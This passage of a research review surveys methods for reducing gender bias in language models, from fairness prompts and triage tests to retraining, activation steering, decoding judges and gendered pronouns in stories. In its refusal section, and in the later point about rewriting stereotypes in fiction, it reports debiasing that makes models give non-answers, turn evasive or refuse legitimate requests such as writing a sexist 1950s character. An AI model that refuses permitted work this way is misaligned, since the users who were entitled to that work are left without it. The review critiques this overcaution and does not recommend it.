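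On general requests, FaIRMaker never lowered the average quality score by more than 0.05 points, and it sometimes raised it a lot. The weakest model's score on one set of requests rose from 1.96 to 2.96. This helps users but makes the debiasing results harder to interpret. In the training pairs, the less biased answers were also better in general, so FaIRMaker may partly have learned to ask for good answers. The judge preferred the weakest model's answers with FaIRMaker on 55.6% of gender-related requests, and some of those preferences probably had little to do with stereotypes.

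### Fairness instructions in emergency triage

A debiasing prompt can also make a model treat men and women less alike. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested this on emergency triage, where a nurse gives each patient an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They used hospital records to write 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions. Both patients in a pair have the same symptoms, vital signs and medications, but one is a woman and the other a man, with first names to match. A pair counts as a flip if the model gives the two patients different levels.

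In the fairness prompt, Young and Matthews told the model to consider only clinical severity and included the sentence "Do NOT let patient demographics influence your clinical judgment." For comparison, they also deleted the patient's name, age and gender from the description and changed any remaining pronouns to "they". The table gives the percentage of pairs that flipped.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness prompt | Details removed |
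|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7 | 34.3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9 | 38.1 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8 | 48.9 | 63.5 |

The fairness prompt nearly tripled Mistral-Small's flip rate and almost quadrupled GPT-4.1-Nano's. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction may have drawn the models' attention to the details they were told to ignore.

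That may be part of it, but the last column suggests that much of the flipping in DeepSeek, Mistral-Small and Nemotron could be noise unrelated to gender. Once the name, age and gender are removed, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical, so any remaining flips would mean that the model gives different answers to the same text. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini, by running 500 cases twice, and found a flip rate of 0.4%.

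A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and didn't mention fairness raised the flip rates of Mistral-Small and GPT-4.1-Nano even further, to 46.9% for both. So these models may simply become erratic when a prompt gives them more to do.

The direction of the flips is better evidence of gender bias than their overall rate, because random flips should disadvantage women and men about equally often. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. The fairness prompt hardly changed this ratio (2.12), while removing the details brought it to 1.00. This improvement doesn't show up in DeepSeek's overall flip rate, which stayed at about 12% throughout.

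For Mistral-Small, the ratio under the fairness prompt was 1.05, which is consistent with mostly random flipping. The result for GPT-4.1-Nano is more worrying because its ratio fell from 1.11 under the ordinary prompt to 0.80 under the fairness prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, flips that disadvantaged women outnumbered those that disadvantaged men by about 0.5% of all pairs. Under the fairness prompt, flips that disadvantaged men were more common, by about 4% of pairs. Noise can't easily explain this change, which is a clear case of overcorrection. The model's agreement with the nurses' original ratings also fell, from 37.4% to 31.1%.

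The fairness prompt worked better on Gemini, reducing its ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 while the model agreed with the nurses as often as before. Since the same prompt helped one model and made another worse, a developer can't rely on results from somebody else's model.

Removing the identifying details isn't a complete solution either, because age matters in triage. Without those details, Nemotron's agreement with the nurses fell from 35.2% to 26.7%.

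### Pretending not to know

A model's answer to a request with gender deleted gives researchers a useful standard. They can compare it with the model's answer when the request includes gender and a debiasing prompt.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each decision came in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blind version that mentioned neither. For every version, they calculated the log-odds of "yes", the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The table shows the average distance between a model's log-odds for the full version and for the blind version.

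| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

All three instructions moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking the model to imagine not knowing moved them by far the furthest. Yet the same instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups. Both can happen if, for example, a prompt makes a model more willing to approve everyone's loan. The gap between men and women can then shrink even as every decision moves away from the one the model would have made blind. A bank that added such a prompt might treat men and women more equally but also lend more than it meant to.

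Some decisions reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured male applicants of every race. When told to answer as if it didn't know their race and gender, it consistently favoured female applicants, and by a larger margin.

The distances exaggerate the practical effect. A model that goes from 99.75% to 99.995% "yes" has moved by about 4, but the applicant gets the same answer. Some of the movement probably comes from the extra text, since any addition to a prompt can change the answer a little. Even so, neither model moved closer to its blind answers, as a model that could ignore the information would have.

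Christian and Mazor then put a redacted copy of the scenario into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that copy. This removed any statistically detectable effect of race or gender, but GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.25 away from its blind answers, those given without ever seeing the person's race or gender. Consulting a separate, blind copy of the model worked best. The original model usually adopted the blind copy's answer when it received it. Its answers were then closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and significant group differences disappeared.

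The models did less well when left to redact questions themselves. Christian and Mazor gave them a tool for sending a redacted question to a fresh copy of the model. GPT-4.1 used it in at most 35% of cases, and almost never when told only not to discriminate. When told to ignore race and gender, it left gendered pronouns in a third of the questions it sent. A developer would do better to handle the redaction separately.

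Blinding, which hides gender from the model, suits loan and promotion decisions because the applicant's gender should not affect them. It is useless when the user has stated a gender for a reason. For example, a copy of the model that isn't given Tom's pronouns has no basis for using "he" to refer to him.

### Refusals and rewritten stereotypes

A model can also avoid a stereotyped answer by giving no usable answer. When Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to answer again without bias, the share of gender questions for which it chose none of the options rose from 0.3% (about 8 questions) to 5.1% (more than 140). Some of these responses may have been formatting errors rather than refusals. Gallegos and colleagues dropped all of these responses from the analysis, so they didn't affect the bias score.

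The extra non-answers did not improve fairness, because the model could already decline politely by answering "unknown". A 5% failure rate might have been acceptable if it had greatly reduced harm. The explanation prompt produced far fewer non-answers (0.8%).

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate form of self-review, which turns five psychological methods for reducing prejudice in people into three-step procedures. In "stereotype replacement", for example, the model identifies a stereotype, considers why it may be inaccurate and replaces it with a neutral or evidence-based statement. In "counter-stereotypical imaging", the model describes someone who doesn't fit the stereotype. It might respond to the claim that women are too emotional to lead by describing Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand.

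Raj and colleagues applied the procedures through examples in the prompt, through training, and through a second pass in which the model revised its first answer. Revision worked best, alone or after training. For each of the three models tested, these two versions had the top two average ranks across five bias benchmarks, ahead of 11 existing debiasing methods. Training alone helped only modestly. The five psychological methods gave similar results on the one model where the researchers compared them, so the choice between them may matter less than having the model revise its answer in a structured way.

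Several competing methods achieved low bias scores only with a sharp loss of accuracy on reasoning questions. Raj and colleagues suggest that vague answers or refusals could be the cause, since a model that has learned to be evasive can't answer ordinary questions either. Their own method largely avoided this loss, reaching an average bias score as low as 2% with 90% accuracy.

But those reasoning questions are about everyday causes and school science. A model could answer all of them correctly and still refuse to write a character who holds sexist views. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their main bias tests mostly involve choosing between fixed options, and that a model might have improved on the tests without changing how it handles social information.

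Replacing stereotypes can also damage fiction. Suppose a playwright asks for a 1950s manager who says that women are too emotional to lead. A model that follows the three steps would recognise the stereotype and replace it with a sentence about judging people on their skills. The manager would then sound modern, and the play would lose the attitude the playwright wanted to portray. To avoid this, the model would first have to check whether the user asked for the stereotype, as the demonstrations in *Acmite* do.

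### Showing the model a solved example

*DR.GAP* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gets the best results for both bias and accuracy. It puts one solved example before each question to show the model how to reason from the text instead of from stereotypes, and it doesn't rely mainly on telling the model to be fair.

Most of Qiu and colleagues' tests involve working out whom a pronoun refers to. In one, a mechanic fixes a housekeeper's car and then "she" issues a receipt. Whoever fixed the car would issue the receipt, so "she" is the mechanic. When the researchers asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model referred to the typical gender of mechanics and housekeepers, so the extra reasoning created another opportunity for stereotyping.

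DR.GAP builds its example in three stages:

1. It finds questions that the target model gets wrong in a stereotyped way but a reference model, usually GPT-4, gets right.
2. The reference model writes out the reasoning, checks it, removes steps that depend on unsupported assumptions about gender, and rewrites the result three times for clarity.
3. Of the examples that don't reduce the target model's accuracy on a set of development questions, DR.GAP keeps the one that gives the lowest bias score.

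Across six models, the chosen example reduced bias on the pronoun tests by an average of 33% to 61%. On WinoGender, one of these tests, it lowered GPT-4o's bias score, which measures a gap in accuracy, from 28.2 to 4.5. A prompt in the style of moral self-correction, with a fairness instruction and step-by-step reasoning, reduced it to 13.3. Counterexamples like the one about Austin raised it to 43.8.

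DR.GAP seems to reduce stereotyping without making the model avoid gender altogether. In a sample of 500 reasoning texts, the number that relied on a stereotype or a biased guess fell from 156 to 80, while the share with a harmless mention of gender stayed at about 57%. This is encouraging for users who state a gender, because a model told that Tom is a man needs to take that into account without drawing conclusions about his job. However, another language model produced most of the labels, and people checked only 50 of the texts.

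The claim that DR.GAP preserves usefulness is weaker. Qiu and colleagues tested it with MMLU's exam questions and with HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the sensible continuation of a passage. Accuracy mostly held up, but GPT-3.5's HellaSwag score fell from 64.6% to 58.8%, and the MMLU score of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, fell from 65.1% to 62.7%. With the moral self-correction prompt, these scores fell less, to 61.3% and 64.9%. DR.GAP's main advantage over a fairness instruction is therefore that it reduces bias more.

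DR.GAP's results still look much better than those of the self-debiasing prompt, which halved GPT-4o's accuracy. One reason is that DR.GAP rejects an example if it makes too many answers wrong. Gallegos and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and tested them only where "unknown" was correct, so their tests would not have revealed overcorrection.

The other reason is the choice of tests. In a pronoun question, the text determines the answer, and relying on a stereotype leads to mistakes. A model that stereotypes less will also get more answers right, so the test can reveal little conflict. The conflict would appear when a user asks for a particular gender or a character who fits the stereotype, but Qiu and colleagues didn't include free writing of that kind.

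The selection method could be adapted fairly easily to preserve the genders users state. Before choosing an example, a developer could test it by having the model write stories about people whose gender the user has stated, and reject it if the model calls Tom "they" when the user called him "he".

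## What happens when the model itself is changed

A debiasing prompt works only while it is in the conversation. Developers who want a lasting change can modify the model itself. This can balance the model's use of "he" and "she" far more than a prompt does, sometimes so much that a gender stated by the user no longer affects which pronoun the model chooses.

### Swapping genders in the training text

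*Counterfactual data augmentation* means training a model on text in which a program has swapped the gendered words. For example:

- before: "The nurse said she would call back this afternoon."
- after: "The nurse said he would call back this afternoon."

The gender-swapped sentence weakens the link between "nurse" and "she". Because the swap is mechanical, Kaneko and colleagues ended up with "He gets pregnant". Researchers are still refining the method. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) tests a version that accounts for context, on models including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

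The swap in the example also unintentionally links "he" to calling back this afternoon. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, suspected that accidental links like this make debiased models worse at other tasks. (This is a different team from the one that tried self-debiasing prompts on GPT-4o.) They made three training sets from a collection of news text: sentences with the gendered words swapped, the original gendered sentences, and sentences with no gendered words. They trained BERT and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 10,000 samples from each set.

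The three measurements taken during training were StereoSet's stereotype score, which is ideally 50; perplexity, as a measure of how much general language ability the model had forgotten; and accuracy on a GLUE task that involves classifying text as positive or negative.

With the swapped text, BERT's stereotype score settled at about 50. The text without gendered words also brought the score to 50, although a model can't learn anything about male nurses from it. BERT had lost much of what it had learned, and a model that chooses at random also scores 50. With the text without gendered words, the score also tended to go past 50 into reversed stereotypes.

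Training BERT on the swapped sentences caused about as much forgetting as training it on the originals, and it did about equally well on the sentiment task after either. Training on the text without gendered words caused much more forgetting and much lower accuracy. So general forgetting lowered accuracy on the sentiment task, and removing the stereotypes seems to have done no more harm than training on ordinary news would have.

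Liu and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that debiasing needs so much text that serious forgetting is unavoidable. Their set-up may exaggerate the problem, because they allowed up to 400 passes through the same samples, while other debiasing experiments have used two or three.

Two common remedies for forgetting did not help. The first was to mix in extra text, here more of the sentences without gendered words, but the more of it was added, the more BERT forgot. The second was a *KL penalty*, which penalises the model during training for moving its predicted probabilities away from the original model's. With the penalty, BERT still reached a good stereotype score but forgot about as much as without it.

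Llama behaved differently. The three kinds of text had similar effects, though the text without gendered words caused slightly more forgetting. The KL penalty reduced forgetting, but it also stopped the debiasing from working, and perplexity still rose from 19 to 40. The explanation based on forgetting therefore depends mostly on the BERT results, and BERT is much less like a modern chatbot than Llama is.

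There is also little sign of the accidental links. Liu and colleagues measured how close BERT's representations of neutral phrases, such as "pay with cash", were to its representations of "he" and "she". Training on the swapped text moved these phrases farther from the pronouns than they were in the original BERT.

### Retraining one block

A sentiment task can't show whether a debiased model still calls Tom "he". Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LFTF*, built a test that comes much closer. It has two sets of unfinished sentences about 262 occupations. In the first set, the gender is open, as in "The nurse smiled because". In the second, a word such as "his" or "her" states it. They recorded the probability that the next word would be "he" or "she" and calculated two scores:

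skew = average of |p(he) − p(she)|

consistency = average of p(right pronoun) − p(wrong pronoun)

The skew score uses the open sentences and is ideally 0. The consistency score uses the sentences with a stated gender and is ideally 1.

LFTF stands for "locating first and then fine-tuning", where fine-tuning means further training of an existing model. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which updates the model's internal representation of the text. Qin and colleagues find the block that changes this representation the most and train only that block to make "he" and "she" equally likely. It was the last block in both models for which they report the location. Their measure doesn't involve gender, although they describe the block it identifies as the one most strongly associated with gender bias. The measure might well identify the last block for sentences unrelated to gender too.

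The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The skew scores are averages over shorter and longer prompts, calculated from the published results. DAMA is an earlier editing method by Limisiewicz and colleagues.

| Method | Skew (ideal 0) | Consistency (ideal 1) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.53 | 72.4% |
| Debiasing prompt | 0.17 | 0.58 | 72.4% |
| Retraining the whole model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 73.0% |
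| DAMA | 0.45 | 0.79 | 71.4% |
| LFTF | 0.10 | 0.67 | 71.4% |

Retraining the whole model removed almost all of the skew, but it also made "he" and "she" about equally likely even when the sentence already contained "his". A developer who looked only at skew and MMLU would have picked this model as the best of the five.

LFTF lowers skew and raises the consistency score, so it seems to avoid the problem. But that score also depends on how often the model uses "he" or "she" at all. A model that gives the right pronoun 55% of the time and the wrong one 2%, with other words making up the rest, scores 0.53. A model that gives them 83.5% and 16.5% of the time scores 0.67, although it is eight times as likely to misgender someone.

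LFTF probably shifted probability from other words to "she" and "he". For a prompt about a nurse, Llama-3-8B originally gave "she" 50% and "he" 5%, which left 45% for other words. After LFTF, it gave each pronoun about 50%, which left 0.1% for "they", "the" and everything else. The model will therefore rarely write that the nurse smiled because "the patient is better" or because "they have finished their shift". This makes the rise in Qwen's consistency score hard to interpret. On Llama-3-8B, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.39. If the two pronouns also take up nearly all of the probability in the consistency test, the wrong one gets about 30%.

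LFTF also made Qwen worse at maths. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 50.2% to 36.9%, and on a harder variant from 31.8% to 21.4%. The model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on the first test and nearly a third on the second, though Qin and colleagues call the decline slight. Its scores on coding and most of the question-answering tests hardly changed.

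Tools designed for editing facts did much worse. Qin and colleagues tried four of them on Llama-3.2-3B, and skew rose from 0.26 to at least 0.90. After "The nurse smiled because", the original model gave "she" a probability of 53% and "he" 2%, while one edited version gave "he" 100%. Consistency fell to zero with all four tools, the score a model would get if it wrote "he" whether the sentence said "his" or "her". These tools replace one answer with another, so they are poorly suited to balancing two answers.

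Retraining can also have helpful side effects. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training three models against only gender bias also improved their accuracy on questions about other attributes, by 3.7% to 14.5% on average. These averages combine several kinds of question, so they could hide losses on some kinds.

### Erasing stereotypes but keeping "king"

Dual debiasing, the method from Limisiewicz and colleagues that tries to keep factual gender, is a direct attempt to prevent this damage. It works on the long lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. Some combinations of these numbers, called *directions*, vary with gender. The method sorts and removes them in three steps:

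1. It runs the model on sentences about 219 stereotyped occupations, and on the same sentences with 13 pairs of words that are gendered by definition, such as "king" and "queen".
2. In each layer to be edited, it measures how strongly each direction varies with the stereotypes and how strongly with factual gender.
3. It changes the layer's parameters to erase the directions that carry stereotypes, but spares those in which the stereotype signal is very small compared with the factual one.

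Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing one signal leaves another intact if the two are independent in a certain sense and lie at right angles, but they say real models are unlikely to meet this condition. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a few strong directions carried factual gender, while hundreds of weak ones carried the stereotypes. Their edit left 12 to 22 directions in each layer unchanged. It erased about 99% of the stereotype signal, but also 54% to 69% of the factual gender signal.

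To see how this affected the model's writing, they used words that people had rated from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for stereotype and once for factual gender. They then fitted this equation:

p(he) − p(she) = a × stereotype rating + b × factual rating + c

Here *a* is the influence of stereotypes on the pronoun, *b* is the influence of factual gender, and *c* is a general preference for "he". A good edit lowers *a* without changing *b*. The table compares dual debiasing with a version that doesn't try to preserve *b*.

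| Model | Edit | Stereotype influence (*a*) | Factual influence (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Llama 2 13B | Erase without sparing | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dual debiasing | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3 8B | Erase without sparing | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dual debiasing | 0.140 | 0.209 |

On Llama 2, the extra step is worthwhile because it preserves 64% of the factual influence instead of 49%, while leaving only slightly more of the stereotype influence. On Llama 3, the gain in factual influence is similar, but 53% of the stereotype influence remains instead of 32%, so the result resembles that of a weaker edit. In both models, words like "king" lose more than a third of their influence on the pronoun.

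Translation is a harder test because translating into German or Czech usually requires choosing a worker's gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a translation model and tested it on English sentences in which a pronoun reveals the worker's gender. If the doctor is "she", the German should be "die Ärztin". The stereotype gap in the next table is how much better the model does on workers whose gender fits the stereotype than on those whose gender doesn't. The male–female gap is how much better it does on men than on women. The last column gives chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations of other English texts match human translations.

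| Language | Edit | Stereotype gap | Male–female gap | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 30.5 | 3.7 | 58.1 |
| German | Erase without sparing | 20.5 | 10.0 | 55.4 |
| German | Dual debiasing | 22.6 | 3.3 | 54.8 |
| Czech | None | 26.3 | 2.1 | 53.8 |
| Czech | Erase without sparing | 21.6 | 17.7 | 50.1 |
| Czech | Dual debiasing | 18.0 | 14.6 | 49.9 |

In German, dual debiasing reduced the stereotype gap by about a quarter, and the male–female gap stayed small. In Czech, it reduced the stereotype gap by nearly a third, but the male–female gap rose from 2.1 to 14.6. Although the Czech model now relied less on stereotypes, it translated references to women much less accurately than references to men, even though the English text stated their gender.

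In Czech, a setting that leaves more directions unchanged halved this new gap to 7.2 but also undid about half of the improvement in the stereotype gap. In German, the same setting made the model 10 points better on women than on men. A developer would therefore have to tune the method separately for each language.

Translations out of English lost three or four points of chrF, while translations into English lost half a point at most, perhaps because English rarely requires a choice of gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that some of the loss could be an artefact, because a biased model would score higher on a test set that mentions more men than women.

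### Steering the model as it writes

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its parameters. Dubey (2025), in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, recorded the activity of GPT-2-large on 70 neutral and 70 biased statements. He subtracted the average for the biased statements from the average for the neutral ones and added the difference to one of the middle layers as the model wrote. Because the statements covered race, age and religion as well as gender, the difference points from biased to neutral text rather than from male to female.

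Dubey's own examples are the best argument against using this version of the method. For "Women are not suitable for", the steered model wrote "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". For "Men should always be the ones who", it wrote that the men should "start the row" and that the women should always allow them to. Dubey counts these as successes, but they are barely coherent and still sexist. GPT-2-large wasn't very coherent without steering either, and a stronger model might produce better text when steered. Dubey prints only three examples and gives no fluency score.

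The statements may be part of the problem. One neutral statement is "The engineer solved the problem efficiently", and one biased statement is "Women are too emotional to be CEOs". A simple classifier could separate the two kinds perfectly using the activity in the layer Dubey steered, but it might have done so by detecting whether a statement was about one person or a group. In that case, adding the difference in activity would change the kind of sentence the model writes without making it much fairer.

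*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) describes a more precise method that targets individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on thousands of feminine, masculine and neutral sentences and picked out the neurons that responded much more to one kind than to the other two. They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in one form, such as the feminine, with the neurons for the other two switched off.

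The measured effects were small. With the larger of two sentence sets, the share of feminine words in Qwen's feminine rewrites rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one word in 600. The largest increase for Llama was 0.89 points. These results were still better than those from two older ways of choosing neurons, which often reduced the form they were supposed to promote. One of them cut the share of neutral words in Llama's neutral rewrites by 10.4 points.

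Neutral wording was the hardest to control. Even with the new method, Llama used slightly fewer neutral words when neutral wording was the goal. Words like "they" and "person" appear in all sorts of sentences, so few neurons may respond only to neutral text.

Human ratings were more promising. Two annotators judged that about 97% of the rewrites matched the requested gender, up from 86% without the intervention. They judged that 93% kept the original meaning, down from 96%, although only one of them saw a decline. Switching neurons off therefore made the model follow an instruction about gender more reliably. But the choice of neurons depends on which gender the user wants, so the software needs that information first.

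These methods also differ in where they locate gender in a model. You et al. found most of their neurons in the first few layers, Limisiewicz et al. edited the upper-middle layers, and Qin et al. retrained the last block. Each team measured something different, so the findings may all be correct, but developers shouldn't expect to find a single gender component they can remove cleanly.

### Choosing among candidate words

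A developer can also leave the model's internal activity alone and control decoding. Ur Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, had a second model judge the candidates for each next word. The judge gives each word a score for fairness and a score for fluency, both from 0 to 1, and the method combines them:

score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency

A higher α puts more weight on fairness, and Ur Raheem mostly used 0.5. The judge was GPT-4o-mini with a suitable prompt rather than a specially trained model. The simplest scheme takes several candidates and keeps the one with the best score. In a second scheme, the judge criticises a word and the model tries again. In a third, the model checks its own word against eight written principles.

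In a test where models filled a blank with one word, GPT-4o-mini's fairness score in English rose from 0.52 to 0.57 with the first scheme, 0.92 with the second and 0.76 with the third. Fluency rose slightly each time. The first scheme had no effect on three small open models in English, because the judge was choosing among nearly identical candidates.

The strong score of 0.92 is partly a result of the method. In the second scheme, the model revises until the judge accepts its answer or the attempts run out, and then the same judge scores the result. Ur Raheem did not have anyone check the scores by hand.

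For longer text, Ur Raheem applied the schemes to every word of 20-word continuations and plotted fairness against fluency. For GPT-4o-mini, the second and third schemes gave the best balance, raising fairness from 0.46 to about 0.65 while keeping fluency above 0.78. He also tried versions that first check whether a word could be biased and skip the judge if not. Their results fell between those of the full schemes and the original model. The small models did badly, with a fluency score as low as 0.14 for Llama 3.2. Ur Raheem thinks writing one word at a time stops small models from planning a sentence. The plot is based on only ten prompts, three or four of them about gender, so small differences between the schemes don't mean much.

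One gender prompt shows a deeper problem. In it, a new lead surgeon walks into the operating room and the nurses look to someone. The original model continued with "him", and the judge scored the passage 0.30 for fairness and 0.70 for fluency. Under the second scheme, the model continued with "her", and the judge scored that passage 1.00 and 0.90. With α at 0.5, the combined scores are 0.50 for the "him" passage and 0.95 for the "her" passage.

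Either pronoun is reasonable here, but a system that always picks the higher-scoring option would make every surgeon a woman, reversing the skew. The judge scores one passage at a time, without access to what the model wrote for the last hundred users. To get a balance, a developer would have to make the system choose between "he" and "she" at random when the gender is open. The judge also receives the text so far, so it could in principle protect a stated gender, but Ur Raheem didn't test this.

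A purpose-built judge wouldn't necessarily be fairer. Developers already train *reward models* to score answers during post-training, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of them. On StereoSet, 12 preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred the anti-stereotype. On the WinoGender pronoun test, six leaned towards men, four leaned towards women and six showed no clear preference. Three of the six with no clear preference on WinoGender preferred stereotypes on StereoSet. A developer who picked a judge because it looked neutral on one test could add stereotypes to the text.

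### Stereotypes that remain inside the model

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured stereotypes both inside models and in their writing, using the same prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse". They had three open models continue each prompt many times and counted how often the person turned out to be a woman, a man or neither:

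bias = (women − men) / (women + men + neutral)

Fine-tuning the models on about 12,000 examples from debiasing datasets and bias tests, including StereoSet and BBQ, moved Llama-3.1-8B's score for electricians from −0.90 (almost always male) to −0.17. The improvement partly comes from avoiding gender, because much of the new text was gender-neutral and the formula gives a zero both to a model that never mentions gender and to one that portrays women and men equally often. Scores on MMLU and IFEval changed little.

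Bouchouchi and colleagues found the direction inside the models that separates words like "woman" and "she" from words like "man" and "he", and measured where each occupation fell along it. Before fine-tuning, nurses were towards the female end and electricians towards the male end. After fine-tuning, the occupations were somewhat closer together, but they were still spread wider than chance would explain, and their order still matched the pattern in the original model's writing.

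The models use this direction when they write. When the researchers removed it from the original Llama's activity, a measure of how far apart the occupations were in its writing fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as after fine-tuning. They didn't test what else this removed. Since they built the direction from words like "he" and "she", removing it might well affect Tom's pronoun too.

The remaining associations affected ordinary requests. Fine-tuning reduced the same measure from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for people learning English, but it didn't reduce stereotyping in bedtime stories. A developer who checked only the simple prompts would have thought the problem was mostly solved. One likely reason is that the training examples looked like test questions rather than stories.

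*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) describes a similar pattern in commercial models, for stereotypes in general, not only gender. Models with safety training showed less bias on tasks that looked like bias tests than on tasks that didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned strongly against the stereotype on one question-answering task. Two versions of Grok 4.1, which the paper treats as an example of a model without such training, were highly stereotyped on every task. The comparison with Grok is weak because models from different companies differ in many other ways.

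A model's internal associations can also contradict its output. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that read images as well as text. When a picture didn't show a worker's gender, the models represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female internally, but some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose. They never represented a worker as male internally and then answered "female". The pattern existed before post-training, and post-training made it stronger.

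What a model encodes and what it writes don't always differ so much. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared encoded and written stereotypes about women in three older models. The two correlated most strongly, at 0.55, in the chat version of Llama 2, so post-training had not disconnected them there.

It isn't obvious that developers should try to erase the gender stereotypes that remain in a model's internal representations after fine-tuning. The strongest reason to do so is that some systems use those representations directly, for example to search or rank documents. Fine-tuning that changes only the model's writing would do little for a job applicant whose CV goes through such a system.

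The remaining associations are also useful in a chatbot. When Bouchouchi and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models to describe people according to traditional gender roles, the stereotypes returned at about their original strength or stronger. They treat such prompts as a way around the debiasing, and they could be right. But a novelist who asks for a 1950s housewife character makes much the same request, and a model with no trace of the association could not write that character convincingly.

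## When the user leaves gender open

A user who asks for a story about a nurse or a talking bear without mentioning gender leaves the character's gender up to the model. Current models are inconsistent here. When they write about people at work, most of the characters are women, except in the manual trades. When they write about animals, most of the characters are "it" or "he". GPT-4o shows both patterns. The result seems to depend heavily on what the story is about and whether the request requires the model to specify a gender.

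### Talking animals

For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh gave six models the start of a story, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving", and asked for up to three more sentences. They used seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) and four places (farm, kitchen, river and store), and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They collected 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in total.

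Coreference software, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, identified each animal's gender, so a "she" that referred to a farmer didn't count as the bear's. The software agreed with human labels on about 95% of 200 stories. It was least accurate on the feminine label, which was wrong about a fifth of the time, so the feminine figures below may be slightly too high.

The first three columns of numbers are percentages of all stories. The last column is calculated from them and shows the percentage of gendered characters who are feminine.

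| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine, among gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All six models | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 5 |
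| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

The models' skew toward masculine characters is much clearer when neutral stories are left out. Among gendered characters, the feminine share is 2.2 / (40.6 + 2.2), or about 5%, compared with 13.4 / (39.8 + 13.4), or about 25%, for people. Including neutral stories can make the models look fair, because they wrote masculine characters about as often as people did and more than half of their characters had no gender. A bias score that counts neutral stories in its denominator, like the one Bouchouchi and colleagues used, gives the models −0.38 on a scale where −1 means all male. Excluding those stories gives −0.90.

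The comparison with people should use only the models' river stories, because people's stories were all set at the river. These model stories were 65.6% neutral, 31.6% masculine and 2.8% feminine. Among those that weren't neutral, 8% were feminine, still far below the 25% for people. Compared with people, the models replaced about a fifth of masculine characters and four-fifths of feminine ones with neutral wording.

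Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutrality can make gender bias worse. Their results are good evidence that neutral wording can hide a skew, but weaker evidence that it causes one. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model and had the highest feminine share among gendered characters, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini were the least neutral and made nearly all their gendered animals male. Mistral was also very neutral, but its gendered characters were almost all masculine. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but GPT-4o would probably produce more male bears if a developer only made it avoid gender less often. Finkley and colleagues recommend spreading genders more evenly across characters, which addresses the skew directly.

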